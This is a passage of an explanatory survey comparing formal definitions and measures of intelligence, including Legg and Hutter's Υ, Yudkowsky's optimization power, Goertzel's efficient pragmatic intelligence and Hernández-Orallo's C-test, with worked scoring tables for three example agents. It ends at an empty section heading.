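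Legg and Hutter answer the objection that a definition of intelligence should be practical by comparing it to the definition of randomness. In mathematics, an infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity at all, which nobody can fully test. If the definition referred to a particular set of tests instead, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define a concept as cleanly as possible and then improve the tests. This is a good defense of using the incomputable K. It is a weaker defense of ignoring how much computation the agent uses, because that is often easy to measure, and leaving it out is a decision about what intelligence is.

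Data efficiency is the only kind of efficiency that Υ rewards. Legg and Hutter write that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible, but in their formula "quickly" means in few rounds, however long each round takes.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions that rely entirely on learning efficiency for assuming unlimited computing time. The criticism also applies to this part of Υ, though the paper is not discussing Υ there. An agent can often learn from fewer observations by analyzing each one more thoroughly. If computing time is unlimited, the agent should always analyze more, however small the benefit.

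### Scoring the three agents

In the three-agent example, E1, E2 and E3 have K values of 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The table shows how much each environment adds to an agent's score.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | Υ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight 2^(−K) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | – |
| Reflex | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.141 |
| Learner | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Searcher | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | 0.406 |

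Searcher ranks first because it gets the full reward everywhere. Its billion steps do not appear in the calculation.

A practical test cannot use these weights for real environments because K is incomputable. In 2006, Legg and Hutter suggested using Levin complexity or the speed prior instead. With Levin complexity, the weights become 2^(−Kt), and the three environments have Kt values of 4, 13 and 8 bits.

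| | E1 | E2 | E3 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight 2^(−Kt) | 0.0625 | 0.000122 | 0.00391 | – |
| Reflex | 0.0313 | 0 | 0.00195 | 0.0332 |
| Learner | 0.05 | 0.0000488 | 0.00313 | 0.0532 |
| Searcher | 0.0625 | 0.000122 | 0.00391 | 0.0665 |

All the scores are lower because the weights are smaller, so scores can only be compared within the same table. As with the speed prior, the slow environment E2 has almost no effect on the scores, which brings those of Reflex and Learner closer to Searcher's.

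The ranking stays the same because the new weights penalize slow environments but not the agent's own computing time. Suppose a fourth agent earned 0.99 in every environment and needed only 1,000 steps, a millionth of what Searcher uses. It would score 0.402 with the original weights and 0.0659 with the new ones, ranking just below Searcher both times.

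## Yudkowsky's proposal to divide optimization by resources, 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a definition in the September blog post *Optimization* that measures how small a target an agent can hit, then divides by the resources the agent used. This definition would rank the fourth agent, with its 1,000 steps, far above Searcher. Yudkowsky expanded on the idea in late October. The economist Robin Hanson objected to the division, and by October 29 Yudkowsky had conceded that it was a poor measure.

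### Rare outcomes, measured in bits

Yudkowsky starts with everything that could have happened, ranked by the agent's own preferences. *Optimization power* depends on what share of these outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all possible outcomes)

Each extra bit of optimization power means a target half the size, so an agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has about 20 bits.

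A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), one of the October posts, works through a puzzle with eight possible states. The solver likes state 8 best and state 7 second best, and does not care which of the other six it gets. State 8 is worth log₂(8/1) = 3 bits. State 7 is worth log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, because two of the eight states are at least as good. Each of the other six is worth log₂(8/8) = 0 bits. An agent with no skill that picks a state at random therefore scores 5/8 of a bit on average.

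Bits add up across separate tasks. Two puzzles with 8 states each have 64 combined states, so solving both perfectly counts as 6 bits. The commenter found it odd that giving a machine a second puzzle should make it more powerful, and suggested averaging over the outcomes a machine tends to produce.

An average would also reduce the effect of luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 100 million scores about 27 bits for that draw. Yudkowsky's own remedy is to count how many possible plans, rather than outcomes, have an expected value for the agent at least as high as that of the plan it chose.

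Most real cases have far too many possible outcomes to count. A Toyota Corolla consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements is a car. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate an exact score for the Corolla and offers the definition as an ideal for cruder measures to approximate.

The score also depends on which outcomes count as possible. One commenter gives the example of searching for the shortest program that prints the human genome. The problem is about equally hard whether the search covers all programs under 1 gigabyte or all those under 10 gigabytes. But the larger space has about 2^(72 billion) times as many programs, and every additional one is longer and therefore worse, so the same compressed genome would score 72 billion more bits. People have to agree on the space before they can compare scores, much as they have to agree on a reference machine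 before they can compare values of K.

### Natural selection and human engineers

Optimization power by itself does not include cost. As a commenter on *Optimization* pointed out, the best method is then usually an exhaustive search.

Yudkowsky's main example is natural selection. It has produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot yet build, so it may well exceed them in bits of optimization. Yudkowsky still calls it stupid by human standards because it needed an entire global ecosystem and billions of years. His post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (October 29, 2008) argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would build things far superior to anything in biology. Nobody can test this, but the speed of engineering progress over the past few centuries makes it believable.

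If natural selection had just tried 10⁴⁴ designs at random, the best would have been about a one-in-10⁴⁴ design, which is 146 bits of optimization. It has done much better because it keeps the changes that work and builds on them, so it does optimize, but it uses enormous resources.

Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". The term "cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, beavers, which build dams, and Deep Blue, which only plays chess. A human can learn to build both hives and dams by watching the animals. Natural selection is also cross-domain because it produced both bees and beavers, so under this definition it differs from an engineer only in efficiency.

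Yudkowsky suggests two ways to measure efficiency. One is to divide optimization by resources, and the other is to ask how much "prior cognitive optimization" it took to make a system that gets the same result with no more resources. The second measure would count the programmers' work against Deep Blue. Human engineers might also have the billions of years of natural selection that shaped their brains counted against them, and would then lose much of their advantage. The word "cognitive" could exclude natural selection, which does not think. However, the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later discussion thread, omits the word and counts any earlier optimization of the system. The debate that followed was almost entirely about dividing by resources.

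### Differences from Υ

| | Υ | Yudkowsky's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an outcome good | Reward from the environment | The agent's own preferences |
| What the score measures | Average reward, from 0 to 1 | Rarity of equally good outcomes, in bits |
| Range of tasks | All computable environments, weighted by 2^(−K) | Many domains, with no stated weights |
| Agent's computing cost | Ignored | Divides the score |

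Yudkowsky wanted to compare agents that want different things, which average utility cannot do. Utilities are numbers for how much an agent values each outcome, and adding 3 to all of them or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. An average of 0.8 for one agent and 0.6 for another therefore doesn't by itself show that the first did better. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by having the environment issue the reward, on the same scale for every agent. Yudkowsky instead uses only how each agent ranks the outcomes.

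The order of the states contains less information than their rewards. In the eight-state puzzle, suppose state 8 gives a reward of 1, state 7 gives 0.99 and the other states give nothing. An agent that always reaches state 7 gets 99% of the possible reward but only 2 of the 3 possible bits. If we cut the reward for state 7 to 0.01, the agent gets only 1% of the possible reward but still has 2 bits.

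Bits are not perfectly comparable between agents either. A commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The AI can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of solar collectors around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. An agent with more detailed preferences could score far higher with much less ability.

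Yudkowsky's measure also requires knowing what the agent prefers. In a test based on Υ, the tester chooses the rewards, but Yudkowsky wants to infer preferences from behavior. This inference is justified only if attributing a goal to something makes it easier to predict. For example, if a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to doesn't help predict the next flip.

### Hanson's objection

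Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense", even if bits are a good way to measure output. Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive and gave an example in which mind A achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and mind B achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, so they score the same. But B's target is 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) times rarer than A's, and B needed only twice the operations to hit it. Yudkowsky concluded that the minds may not be equally well designed, and that B is probably the better one.

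If a guess takes one operation, a trillion random guesses will typically find something about as good as the best in a trillion, which is 40 bits. Mind A therefore does no better than random guessing. A guesser would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to match mind B, 600 billion times as many as B used, yet the division gives both minds the same score.

Dividing optimization by resources also gives a guesser a higher score for stopping early. A thousand guesses produce about 10 bits of optimization and a million produce about 20, so the longer search produces twice the bits but uses a thousand times the resources. By this measure, continuing makes the guesser 500 times less intelligent. Legg and Hutter's rat presents a similar problem.

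Levin counts each doubling of time as one bit, which suggests subtracting instead of dividing. Subtracting the base-2 logarithm of the operations from the bits leaves A with about 0 and B with about 39. If each guess took more operations, both results would rise equally, by 10 bits for 1,000 operations per guess.

The choice of outcome space affects the division too. Suppose we add outcomes worse than anything A or B achieved, until the space is 2²⁰ times as large. Both minds gain 20 bits for the same work. A now has 60 bits per trillion operations and B has 50, so A ranks first. If we subtracted instead of dividing, B would still lead by 39 bits.

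Hanson instead proposed a *production function*, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs, such as how a farm's harvest depends on land, labor and fertilizer. For an agent, the function would give its output on a task for any combination of inputs and features. One could then calculate how much the output grows when one input increases a little, without assuming that doubling the input doubles the output. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to decide which inputs or features count as intelligence.

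Yudkowsky replied that this growth rate also comes from dividing a small amount of output by a small amount of resources. That is true, but the rate can change along the curve, and we can't see the change from a single ratio. One commenter similarly pointed out that we can't compare A and B properly without knowing what each would achieve with the other's resources. A production function would include that information.

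Economists have since used the approach for AI. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model an economy with separate physical and intelligence sectors to predict how AI affects wages and output. They treat intelligence as an input and do not use it to rank agents.

### What remained of the proposal

Yudkowsky wrote that dividing by resources was "not a very good measure" and mainly served as a reminder to pay attention to resources. He fell back on a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. This is enough to rank human engineers above natural selection, if he is right about what they could do with 10⁴⁴ experiments.

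Some pairs of programs can't be ranked, because each is better on a different budget. For example, one program might reach 30 bits of optimization with a million operations and 31 with two million, while another reaches 20 with a million and 35 with two million. Later definitions rank such pairs by fixing one budget for all agents.

"The same resources" is also hard to define, because one program may use less memory but more processor time than another. Economists would convert both into money, but Yudkowsky objected that this lets hedge funds set the values, so a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid prices. An observer also can't infer the right exchange rate from an agent's behavior. If a mind treats a unit of memory as worth two units of processor time, memory may be twice as useful, or the mind may be half as good at using its processor.

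Information is even harder to count. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so information does not add up the way land or labor does. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about more than Einstein could, but is no more intelligent than before. To correct for this by dividing by resources, we would have to decide how large a resource the password is.

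MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) still uses the ratio, giving "optimization power divided by resources used" as the institute's working definition and describing it as imprecise. MIRI argues that if two agents are equally able to get what they want and one needs far more resources, the other seems to be acting more intelligently. That is a good reason to prefer the agent that uses fewer resources when both are equally successful, which the partial ordering can accommodate, but it does not support dividing when the agents achieve different amounts.

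A footnote suggests a more precise version, with a standard set of preferences and environments and a penalty for using resources. It also cites Ben Goertzel, who had published a formal ratio in 2010. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) reviews several proposals for measuring optimization itself and asks whether it could have a standard unit, as information has had since Claude Shannon's work.

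### The three agents in bits

Optimization power depends on how rare an outcome is, which can't be calculated from the expected rewards in the three-agent example. This section therefore assumes that each agent always gets exactly its expected reward, and that a share of 2^(−30r) of the possible outcomes in each environment has a reward of at least r. A reward of 1 then corresponds to 30 bits, and 0.5 to 15 bits. Yudkowsky's proposal has no weights for different domains, so the table uses a simple average over the three environments.

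| | Average bits | Steps | Bits per step | Bits minus log₂ of steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reflex | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Learner | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| Searcher | 30 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.1 |

Searcher ranks first in bits, Reflex in bits per step, and Learner under subtraction. Searcher does badly under subtraction because a billion blind guesses, at one step each, would also achieve about 30 bits.

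The ranking under division hardly depends on the invented shares. Learner takes 100 times as many steps as Reflex, so it would need more than 100 times as many bits to rank above Reflex. The ranking under subtraction changes more easily. If a full reward were worth 60 bits instead of 30, Searcher would have 30.1 bits left and Learner would have 30.0.

Yudkowsky's partial ordering does not rank the three agents, because each uses a different number of steps and the example does not give what Reflex would achieve with 1,000 steps.

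### Ord's ten million bits

The philosopher Toby Ord questioned whether bits measure anything like difficulty. In Ord's example, a program has to output 10 million bits. In one version, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the other version, the output must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Success counts as fewer bits because far more outputs qualify. Yet composing a song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

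In his reply, Yudkowsky calls the first task the "alternating-bits problem", which is a different task but also has exactly two solutions. He argues that the task looks easy to us because we immediately think of a short program that solves it and do not notice the work of inventing that program. Another kind of mind might find songs easy and need intense effort to get the bits right. For someone who could only submit random strings and hear "right" or "wrong", the task with two solutions would be harder. Yudkowsky therefore treats optimization as the basic concept, which could be used to build a more complicated measure of what impresses humans.

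The last part of the reply depends on the test returning only "right" or "wrong". A commenter objected that with a graded score, the bits would again be much easier than the song. If the score is the number of neighboring pairs that match, a searcher can flip every bit after a given position, which changes only the pair at that position, and keep the change if the score rises. Doing this for every pair takes at most 9,999,999 tries. With only "right" or "wrong", random guessing would take about 2^9,999,999 tries on average.

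Yudkowsky's point about the short program resembles universal search. A short program can print ten million zeros in about ten million steps, which add only 23 bits to its Levin complexity. A pleasant song probably needs a much longer program. Ordering the tasks by Levin complexity would therefore give much the same result as Ord's ordering, while using optimization power reverses the order.

Dividing by resources makes the mismatch worse. The program that prints zeros scores about one bit per step. If good songs were common enough to be worth 9 million bits, and composing one took 10¹⁵ steps, the composer would score about a hundred-millionth of a bit per step. Only the "cross-domain" part of Yudkowsky's definition keeps the zero printer from counting as highly intelligent, because the printer can do nothing else. Ord asked for an example that would measure intelligence across several domains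 as well as optimization power in one, but intelligence across domains can't be calculated without weights for them.

### Resources with no other use

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* raised the more basic question of why resources should matter at all. The commenter defined a resource as something that an agent could use for several goals but that, once used for one, is no longer available for the others. Resources matter because using one for a goal means giving up its other uses, and economists call the lost alternative the *opportunity cost*. An agent that has a computer for one night and cares only about solving one problem by morning loses nothing by running the machine all night, but if it has ten problems to solve, every hour on one is an hour less for the other nine.

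The commenter concludes that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. An agent's ultimate goals already include everything it could want the resources for, so it makes no sense to ask how efficiently it achieves them. If the agent cares about saving electricity, for example, a wasteful plan already ranks lower, and dividing by the electricity used would count it twice.

This works as long as waste leaves the agent with a worse outcome. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) makes that assumption explicit, arguing that Yudkowsky's bits already include processor time and memory. An AI that calculates forever without acting achieves nothing, so its optimization power is zero. The score then applies to a program running on particular hardware with a particular deadline, and an exhaustive search will score higher with ten years than with ten minutes.

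In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment does not change while the agent computes, so the agent loses nothing by computing longer, and an exhaustive search never runs out of time.

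## Goertzel's definitions with explicit priors and costs, 2010

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose OpenCog project aims to build a general intelligence, wanted a definition closer to how people and working AI systems behave. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) changes Legg and Hutter's formula in two steps. In the first, *pragmatic general intelligence*, whoever applies the definition chooses how much each environment and goal counts. The second, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, also divides what the agent achieves by the resources it uses, an approach Yudkowsky had proposed and given up in 2008.

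People can do many things, but not equally well. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, point out that humans are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in 17 dimensions. A program for a 17-dimensional world need only be a few bits longer than one for a three-dimensional world, so Υ gives noticeable weight to skill in 17 dimensions, even though nobody will ever use it.

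### Weights for environments and goals

Legg and Hutter let the environment determine the goal, but Goertzel separates the two. A house is one environment, but a robot in it might have the goal of vacuuming the floor or of setting the table. In the notation of Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, the pragmatic general intelligence of an agent π is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × V(π, μ, g, T)

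where the sum is over all environments μ, goals g and time intervals T, and

- ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, which replaces 2^(−K)
- γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in environment μ
- τ(g, μ, |T|) is 1 if it makes sense to judge that goal over an interval of length |T|, and 0 if it does not
- V(π, μ, g, T) is the total reward the agent can expect for goal g during T.

The weights ν and γ are *priors*, probability distributions that someone chooses before the test.

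Suppose a robot spends 90% of its time in a house and 10% in an office, and these are the weights of the two environments. In the house, vacuuming has a weight of 0.7 and setting the table 0.3. The office has only one goal, delivering the mail. Each goal has one suitable interval, such as an hour. If the robot's expected rewards are 0.8 for vacuuming, 0.1 for the table and 0.4 for the mail, its score is

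0.9 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.571

If ν and γ both favor simplicity in the way Legg and Hutter do, the measure becomes Υ. In *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2013) consider whether Υ could give any desired weights with a suitable choice of reference machine. They think this isn't always possible, because Υ's weights always fall exponentially with program length and a chosen prior might fall at some other rate.

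AIXI still does well if using more computation doesn't lower an agent's score. Goertzel and colleagues expect AIXI's score to approach the maximum as it gains experience, because it would learn which environments and goals are common. But if early rewards count much more than late ones, AIXI might do far worse than an agent whose designers built in that knowledge.

Because the weights can be chosen freely, Goertzel's sums can be infinite, unlike Υ. If a goal has a natural interval of ten rounds, the formula counts rounds 1 to 10, rounds 2 to 11 and so on forever. An agent that earns 0.5 in every interval has an infinite score, unless the total reward is capped, as it is in Legg and Hutter's definition. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that giving up Legg and Hutter's weights meant losing the proof of convergence, and they define the measures only where the sums are finite.

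### Dividing by resources

The efficient version is

Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × [η(Q) / Q] × V(π, μ, g, T)

where the sum now also covers every possible amount of resources Q. Q is a single positive number that combines time, memory and energy, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses exactly that amount on goal g in environment μ during T. The formula needs a probability because an agent that acts partly at random may use more on one attempt than on the next. Goertzel does not specify how to convert memory or energy into time.

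In the three-agent example, suppose each environment has one goal and one interval, the weights are 2^(−K), and Q is the number of steps. Each agent always uses the same number of steps, so its efficient score is Υ divided by that number.

| | Υ | Steps | Efficient score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reflex | 0.141 | 10 | 0.014 |
| Learner | 0.275 | 1,000 | 0.000275 |
| Searcher | 0.406 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000000004 |

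This ranking reverses Υ's. Reflex scores about 51 times as much as Learner and 35 million times as much as Searcher, although it earns nothing in E2. AIXI has no score because no finite amount of computation is enough to run it.

An agent can always improve its score by using fewer steps, but earning more reward can only help so much, because no reward here exceeds 1. Even an agent that earned full reward in every environment would have to use 28 steps or fewer to beat Reflex. An agent that used one step and earned 0.1 everywhere would score 0.041, almost three times as much as Reflex. The fourth agent from earlier, which earns 0.99 everywhere with 1,000 steps, scores only 0.0004.

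Yudkowsky's ratio also favored agents that use few resources, but bits have no fixed upper limit, so a capable agent could in principle make up for using many. When rewards are between 0 and 1, it is almost impossible for an agent to make up for using a thousand times more resources than another.

Changing the priors does little to change the ranking. Learner overtakes Reflex only if E2, where Reflex earns nothing, has more than 99.2% of the total weight. Searcher cannot overtake Learner under any weights.

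The ratio measures the right thing when there are enough separate tasks and every partial success is useful. Reflex can make 100 million attempts in the time Searcher needs for one, and under those conditions it does produce 35 million times as much reward. But for someone with a single problem like E2, 100 million attempts by Reflex are useless. The ratio is appropriate only if many small successes can replace a large one, which is often false for the problems people consider to require intelligence.

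### Averages of ratios

When an agent's resource use Q varies, the formula averages 1/Q, which differs from dividing 1 by the average of Q. Suppose the household robot uses 2 units of computation on half of its vacuuming attempts and 8 on the other half. The average of 1/Q is (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.3125, while 1 divided by the average use of 5 units is 0.2.

This can change a ranking. Suppose another robot vacuums equally well but always uses 4 units, so it scores 0.8/4 = 0.2. The first robot ranks higher under Goertzel's formula, with 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25, but lower if we divide average reward by average use, with 0.8/5 = 0.16. Dividing the averages is natural for an owner who pays for every unit, since over 1,000 attempts the first robot uses 5,000 units and the second uses 4,000.

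The formula also multiplies the average of 1/Q by the agent's average reward, regardless of whether the attempts with low Q earned that reward. For example, a version of Searcher could toss a coin before it starts. On heads it gives up after one step and earns nothing, and on tails it searches as usual. Its average reward is 0.5 in every environment, and its average of 1/Q is also about 0.5, almost entirely because of the attempts on which it gave up. Its efficient score is 0.406 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, about seven times Reflex's and 250 million times that of the ordinary Searcher.

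Dividing each attempt's reward by its cost before averaging would remove this loophole. The coin-tossing Searcher would then score half as much as the ordinary one. Dividing average reward by average cost would give the two equal scores, because giving up half the time halves both averages. Either change would be small, and neither would stop a crude agent from ranking first if it used very little computation on every attempt.

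### Estimating a real agent's score

Both of Goertzel's measures cover many environments and goals, but a real agent has one life in one environment and may not have explicit rewards. Goertzel and colleagues mention people who pursue true love, world peace or the proof of interesting theorems. Such people define their own goals, and an external reward signal does not describe them well.

Goertzel and colleagues therefore treat the rewards as part of an imagined test of how well the agent would do if it were pursuing a given goal in a given environment. They considered adding up what the agent has achieved in its life, but this would not separate the agent's contribution from everyone else's. For example, the owner of a successful company may have inherited it. Working out the owner's contribution would mean asking what would have happened without the owner, which is also an imagined situation.

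Their method adds an observer, a program that watches an agent X and predicts its actions. The observer's model of X then takes the test in X's place. Among the possible observers, they choose the one with the highest value of

prior probability of the observer × [Σ sim(X, Y) × p(Y)] / [Σ sim(X, Y)]

where the sums are over all agents Y that could live in the same environment, including X. Here p(Y) measures how well the observer predicts Y, and sim(X, Y) is larger for agents more similar to X. One option is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of edits that turn one agent's program into the other's.

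Suppose X has only one relative, two edits away, so its similarity to X is 1/3. One observer predicts X with a success of 0.9 and the relative with 0.3, for a weighted average of 0.75. Another predicts both with a success of 0.8, so its average is also 0.8. If the two observers are equally probable in advance, the second ranks higher, even though it is slightly worse at predicting X. This makes some sense, because an observer that also predicts similar agents is less likely to have matched X's past actions by luck.

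Goertzel and colleagues call the method "a bit messy", and it would be hard to apply. Counting edits requires X's program, which nobody has when X is a person. Two models can also fit everything X has done but predict different behavior in new situations. For example, someone who has never seen a chessboard might be a potential grandmaster or hopeless at the game.

Resource use is even harder to infer. Searcher and a table of Searcher's actions behave identically, so an observer that sees only their actions would build the same model for both. The efficient version therefore requires measuring the agent's resource use separately. This is feasible for a computer program but much less so for a brain, where it is unclear which activity belongs to which task.

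### Degree of generality

A high score can come from a single kind of task. Goertzel's third measure, *intellectual breadth*, describes how evenly an agent's score is spread. For each combination of environment, goal and interval, one multiplies the weight by the agent's expected reward per unit of resources, then divides by the total so that the results are shares s that add up to 1. The breadth is the entropy of these shares:

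H = −Σ s × log₂ s

An agent whose whole score comes from one task has a breadth of 0. If the score comes equally from three tasks, the breadth is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

| | Share from E1 | Share from E2 | Share from E3 | Breadth (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reflex | 89% | 0% | 11% | 0.50 |
| Learner | 73% | 18% | 9% | 1.10 |
| Searcher | 62% | 31% | 8% | 1.24 |

Computing cost does not affect this table because each agent's cost is the same in all three environments and cancels out. Goertzel and colleagues define a "narrow AI" as an agent with relatively high efficient intelligence and relatively low breadth. Reflex fits that definition because it has the highest efficient intelligence and the lowest breadth of the three agents.

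Breadth is largely independent of ability. The one-step agent that earns 0.1 everywhere has the same breadth as Searcher. Goertzel and colleagues note that a system could be very broad by being equally stupid at everything.

The measure would also count an agent that earned 0.125 in E1, 0.25 in E2 and 1 in E3 as more general than Searcher, which gets full reward everywhere. The agent's lower rewards in E1 and E2 happen to balance the weights, giving it three equal shares and the maximum breadth of 1.58 bits. If Searcher needed only 10 steps in E1 and still a billion in the others, almost its entire score would come from E1 and its breadth would fall to nearly zero, with no change in what it can do. Goertzel and colleagues mention that one could leave cost out of the measure, but they suspect including it is more promising.

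They also point out that the measure ignores connections between tasks. An agent that scores equally on 100 slight variations of chess and on nothing else has a breadth of 6.6 bits, the same as an agent that scores equally on 100 unrelated tasks. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) uses a related idea and interprets intelligence in terms of how complex a domain is and how uniformly the agent succeeds within it.

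### Who chooses the priors

Goertzel's priors make it possible to measure an agent's intelligence relative to the world it lives in. A household robot should get more credit for handling kitchens than for predicting strings of bits, and a designer with limited computing power needs to know which abilities matter. Goertzel and colleagues did not specify the priors for everyday human life, though Goertzel had already suggested a direction.

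Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, proposes measuring the simplicity of a goal or environment by how easily members of a community can communicate it to each other. They might describe it in words, point to it, demonstrate it, draw it or show what they are trying to do. Tying a knot takes many words to describe but only a short demonstration, so it would count as fairly simple. Goertzel and colleagues argue for the hypothesis that a prior based on this measure favors minds with separate but cooperating systems for facts, skills, sensory memories, attention and goals, a design they also consider right for an AI. They do not calculate the prior for any actual goal.

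The communication prior was meant to avoid treating humans as the standard, but whether it does depends on the community. If the community's members have human bodies and senses, tasks that suit humans will get most of the weight, and human-like minds will score well partly for that reason.

The choice of priors can decide which of two agents scores higher. Suppose a second robot delivers mail perfectly but can do nothing in a house. With 90% of the weight on the house, the mail robot scores 0.1 and the household robot 0.571. With 90% on the office, the mail robot scores 0.9 and the household robot 0.419. Υ also depends on the choice of reference machine, but it fixes one rule for weighting all environments. Goertzel's formula accepts any weights, so two people who agree on every fact about the robots can still disagree about which is more intelligent.

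Goertzel and Monroe accept this as a weakness. They argue that the choice of complexity measure stops mattering for very large objects, but that intelligence in the real world always deals with medium-sized ones. They also suggest that much of intelligence may consist of finding the right language to describe the world. If so, whoever chooses the priors does some of the most important work before the agent is tested.

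### Goertzel's revisions

By 2017 Goertzel had become more doubtful about defining intelligence through goals. Goertzel and Monroe describe an alternative in which the core of intelligence is changing oneself to understand the world in new ways and find new goals. Under either formula, such changes raise an agent's score only if they increase the reward for goals already on the list.

The 2021 account keeps both formulas but narrows what they measure. Goertzel says that no number or list of numbers can capture intelligence in general. Skill at achieving goals is one of several measurable aspects, along with joy (patterns that persist over time), growth (the creation of new patterns) and choice. Goertzel also argues that engineers should not build real systems to maximize a single quantity.

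As an alternative to the ratio, Goertzel suggests treating time, memory, energy and goal achievement as separate objectives. One agent then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, a rule known as Pareto dominance. This avoids having to decide how much memory is equivalent to a second of computing time, and a crude agent cannot rank above a more capable one just by using fewer resources.

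In the three-agent example, this leaves Reflex, Learner and Searcher unranked relative to each other, because each gets more reward than the agents that use fewer steps. The agent that earns 0.99 everywhere with 1,000 steps ranks above Learner, which uses the same number of steps and earns at most 0.8. It does not rank above Searcher, which earns 1 but uses a million times as many steps.

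## Tests that sample environments or run against a clock, 2010 to 2013

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and Goertzel's formulas need priors for everyday life that nobody has written down. A practical test has to use a finite number of environments and set a time limit for each answer. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had been designing tests based on program length since the late 1990s.

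### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998. It consists of letter series ranked by their Levin complexity (Kt). One item has a Kt of 12:

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The next letter is g. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters go backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x), and the letters between them go forward two at a time (a, c, e, g).

Most series fit more than one pattern. The C-test uses only series whose shortest pattern has no exceptions and no alternative of similar complexity, so one answer is much more plausible than the others. People's results on the test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test.

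Kt includes the running time of the program that generates the series, so a pattern that takes longer to compute makes an item harder. It does not include the time someone needs to find the answer.

In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on some IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explain that the programmers built a few question formats into the program, such as filling in a missing letter or number, because most of the questions they had seen used those formats. This weakened the case for the C-test, which uses the same kind of question. Its items also leave no room for exploring or planning, because the test taker cannot influence what comes next.

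### Problems with sampling from Υ

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to build an interactive test for humans, animals and machines of any speed. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate of the subject's intelligence, which improves the longer the test runs.

If a test drew environments at random with Υ's weights, the 16 or so environments of at most 4 bits would, by their estimate, have about 95% of the weight. They also doubt that an agent that solves every environment below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well in all of them.

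Choosing environments with a higher K would not necessarily make the test harder. Suppose an environment has two possible actions and is simple except for a complicated region that the agent can reach only through one particular sequence of 20 actions. The program is long because it has to describe that region, but an agent acting at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting there. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) instead based difficulty on the complexity of an acceptable policy for the task.

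Many simple environments are also useless for comparing agents, such as one that gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require that after any sequence of actions, the agent can still affect its total reward within a fixed number of further actions. This requirement allows permanent mistakes. Checkers fails it because some positions are lost whatever the player does. Scoring a loss in 45 moves higher than a loss in 25 would help.

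Rewards in their test range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0. In one example, a robot has three buttons, one for each of three cells. A white ball and a black ball are in two of the cells. The robot gets a reward of 1 for pressing the white ball's button, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty cell's. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there. Always pressing the first button therefore averages 0.5, always pressing either of the others averages −0.25, and pressing at random averages 0.

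The test also needs environments that respond quickly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with

Ktmax(μ, n) = min { length(p) + log₂(longest response time of p) }

where the minimum is over programs p for the environment μ, and the longest response time covers every possible sequence of up to n actions. A 30-bit program that never takes more than 1,024 steps to respond has a total of 40 bits. The limit n makes the measure computable. It is also necessary for environments that keep slowing down, such as one that checks in round i whether i is a prime number. Without a limit, its longest response time would be infinite.

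### Physical time in the score

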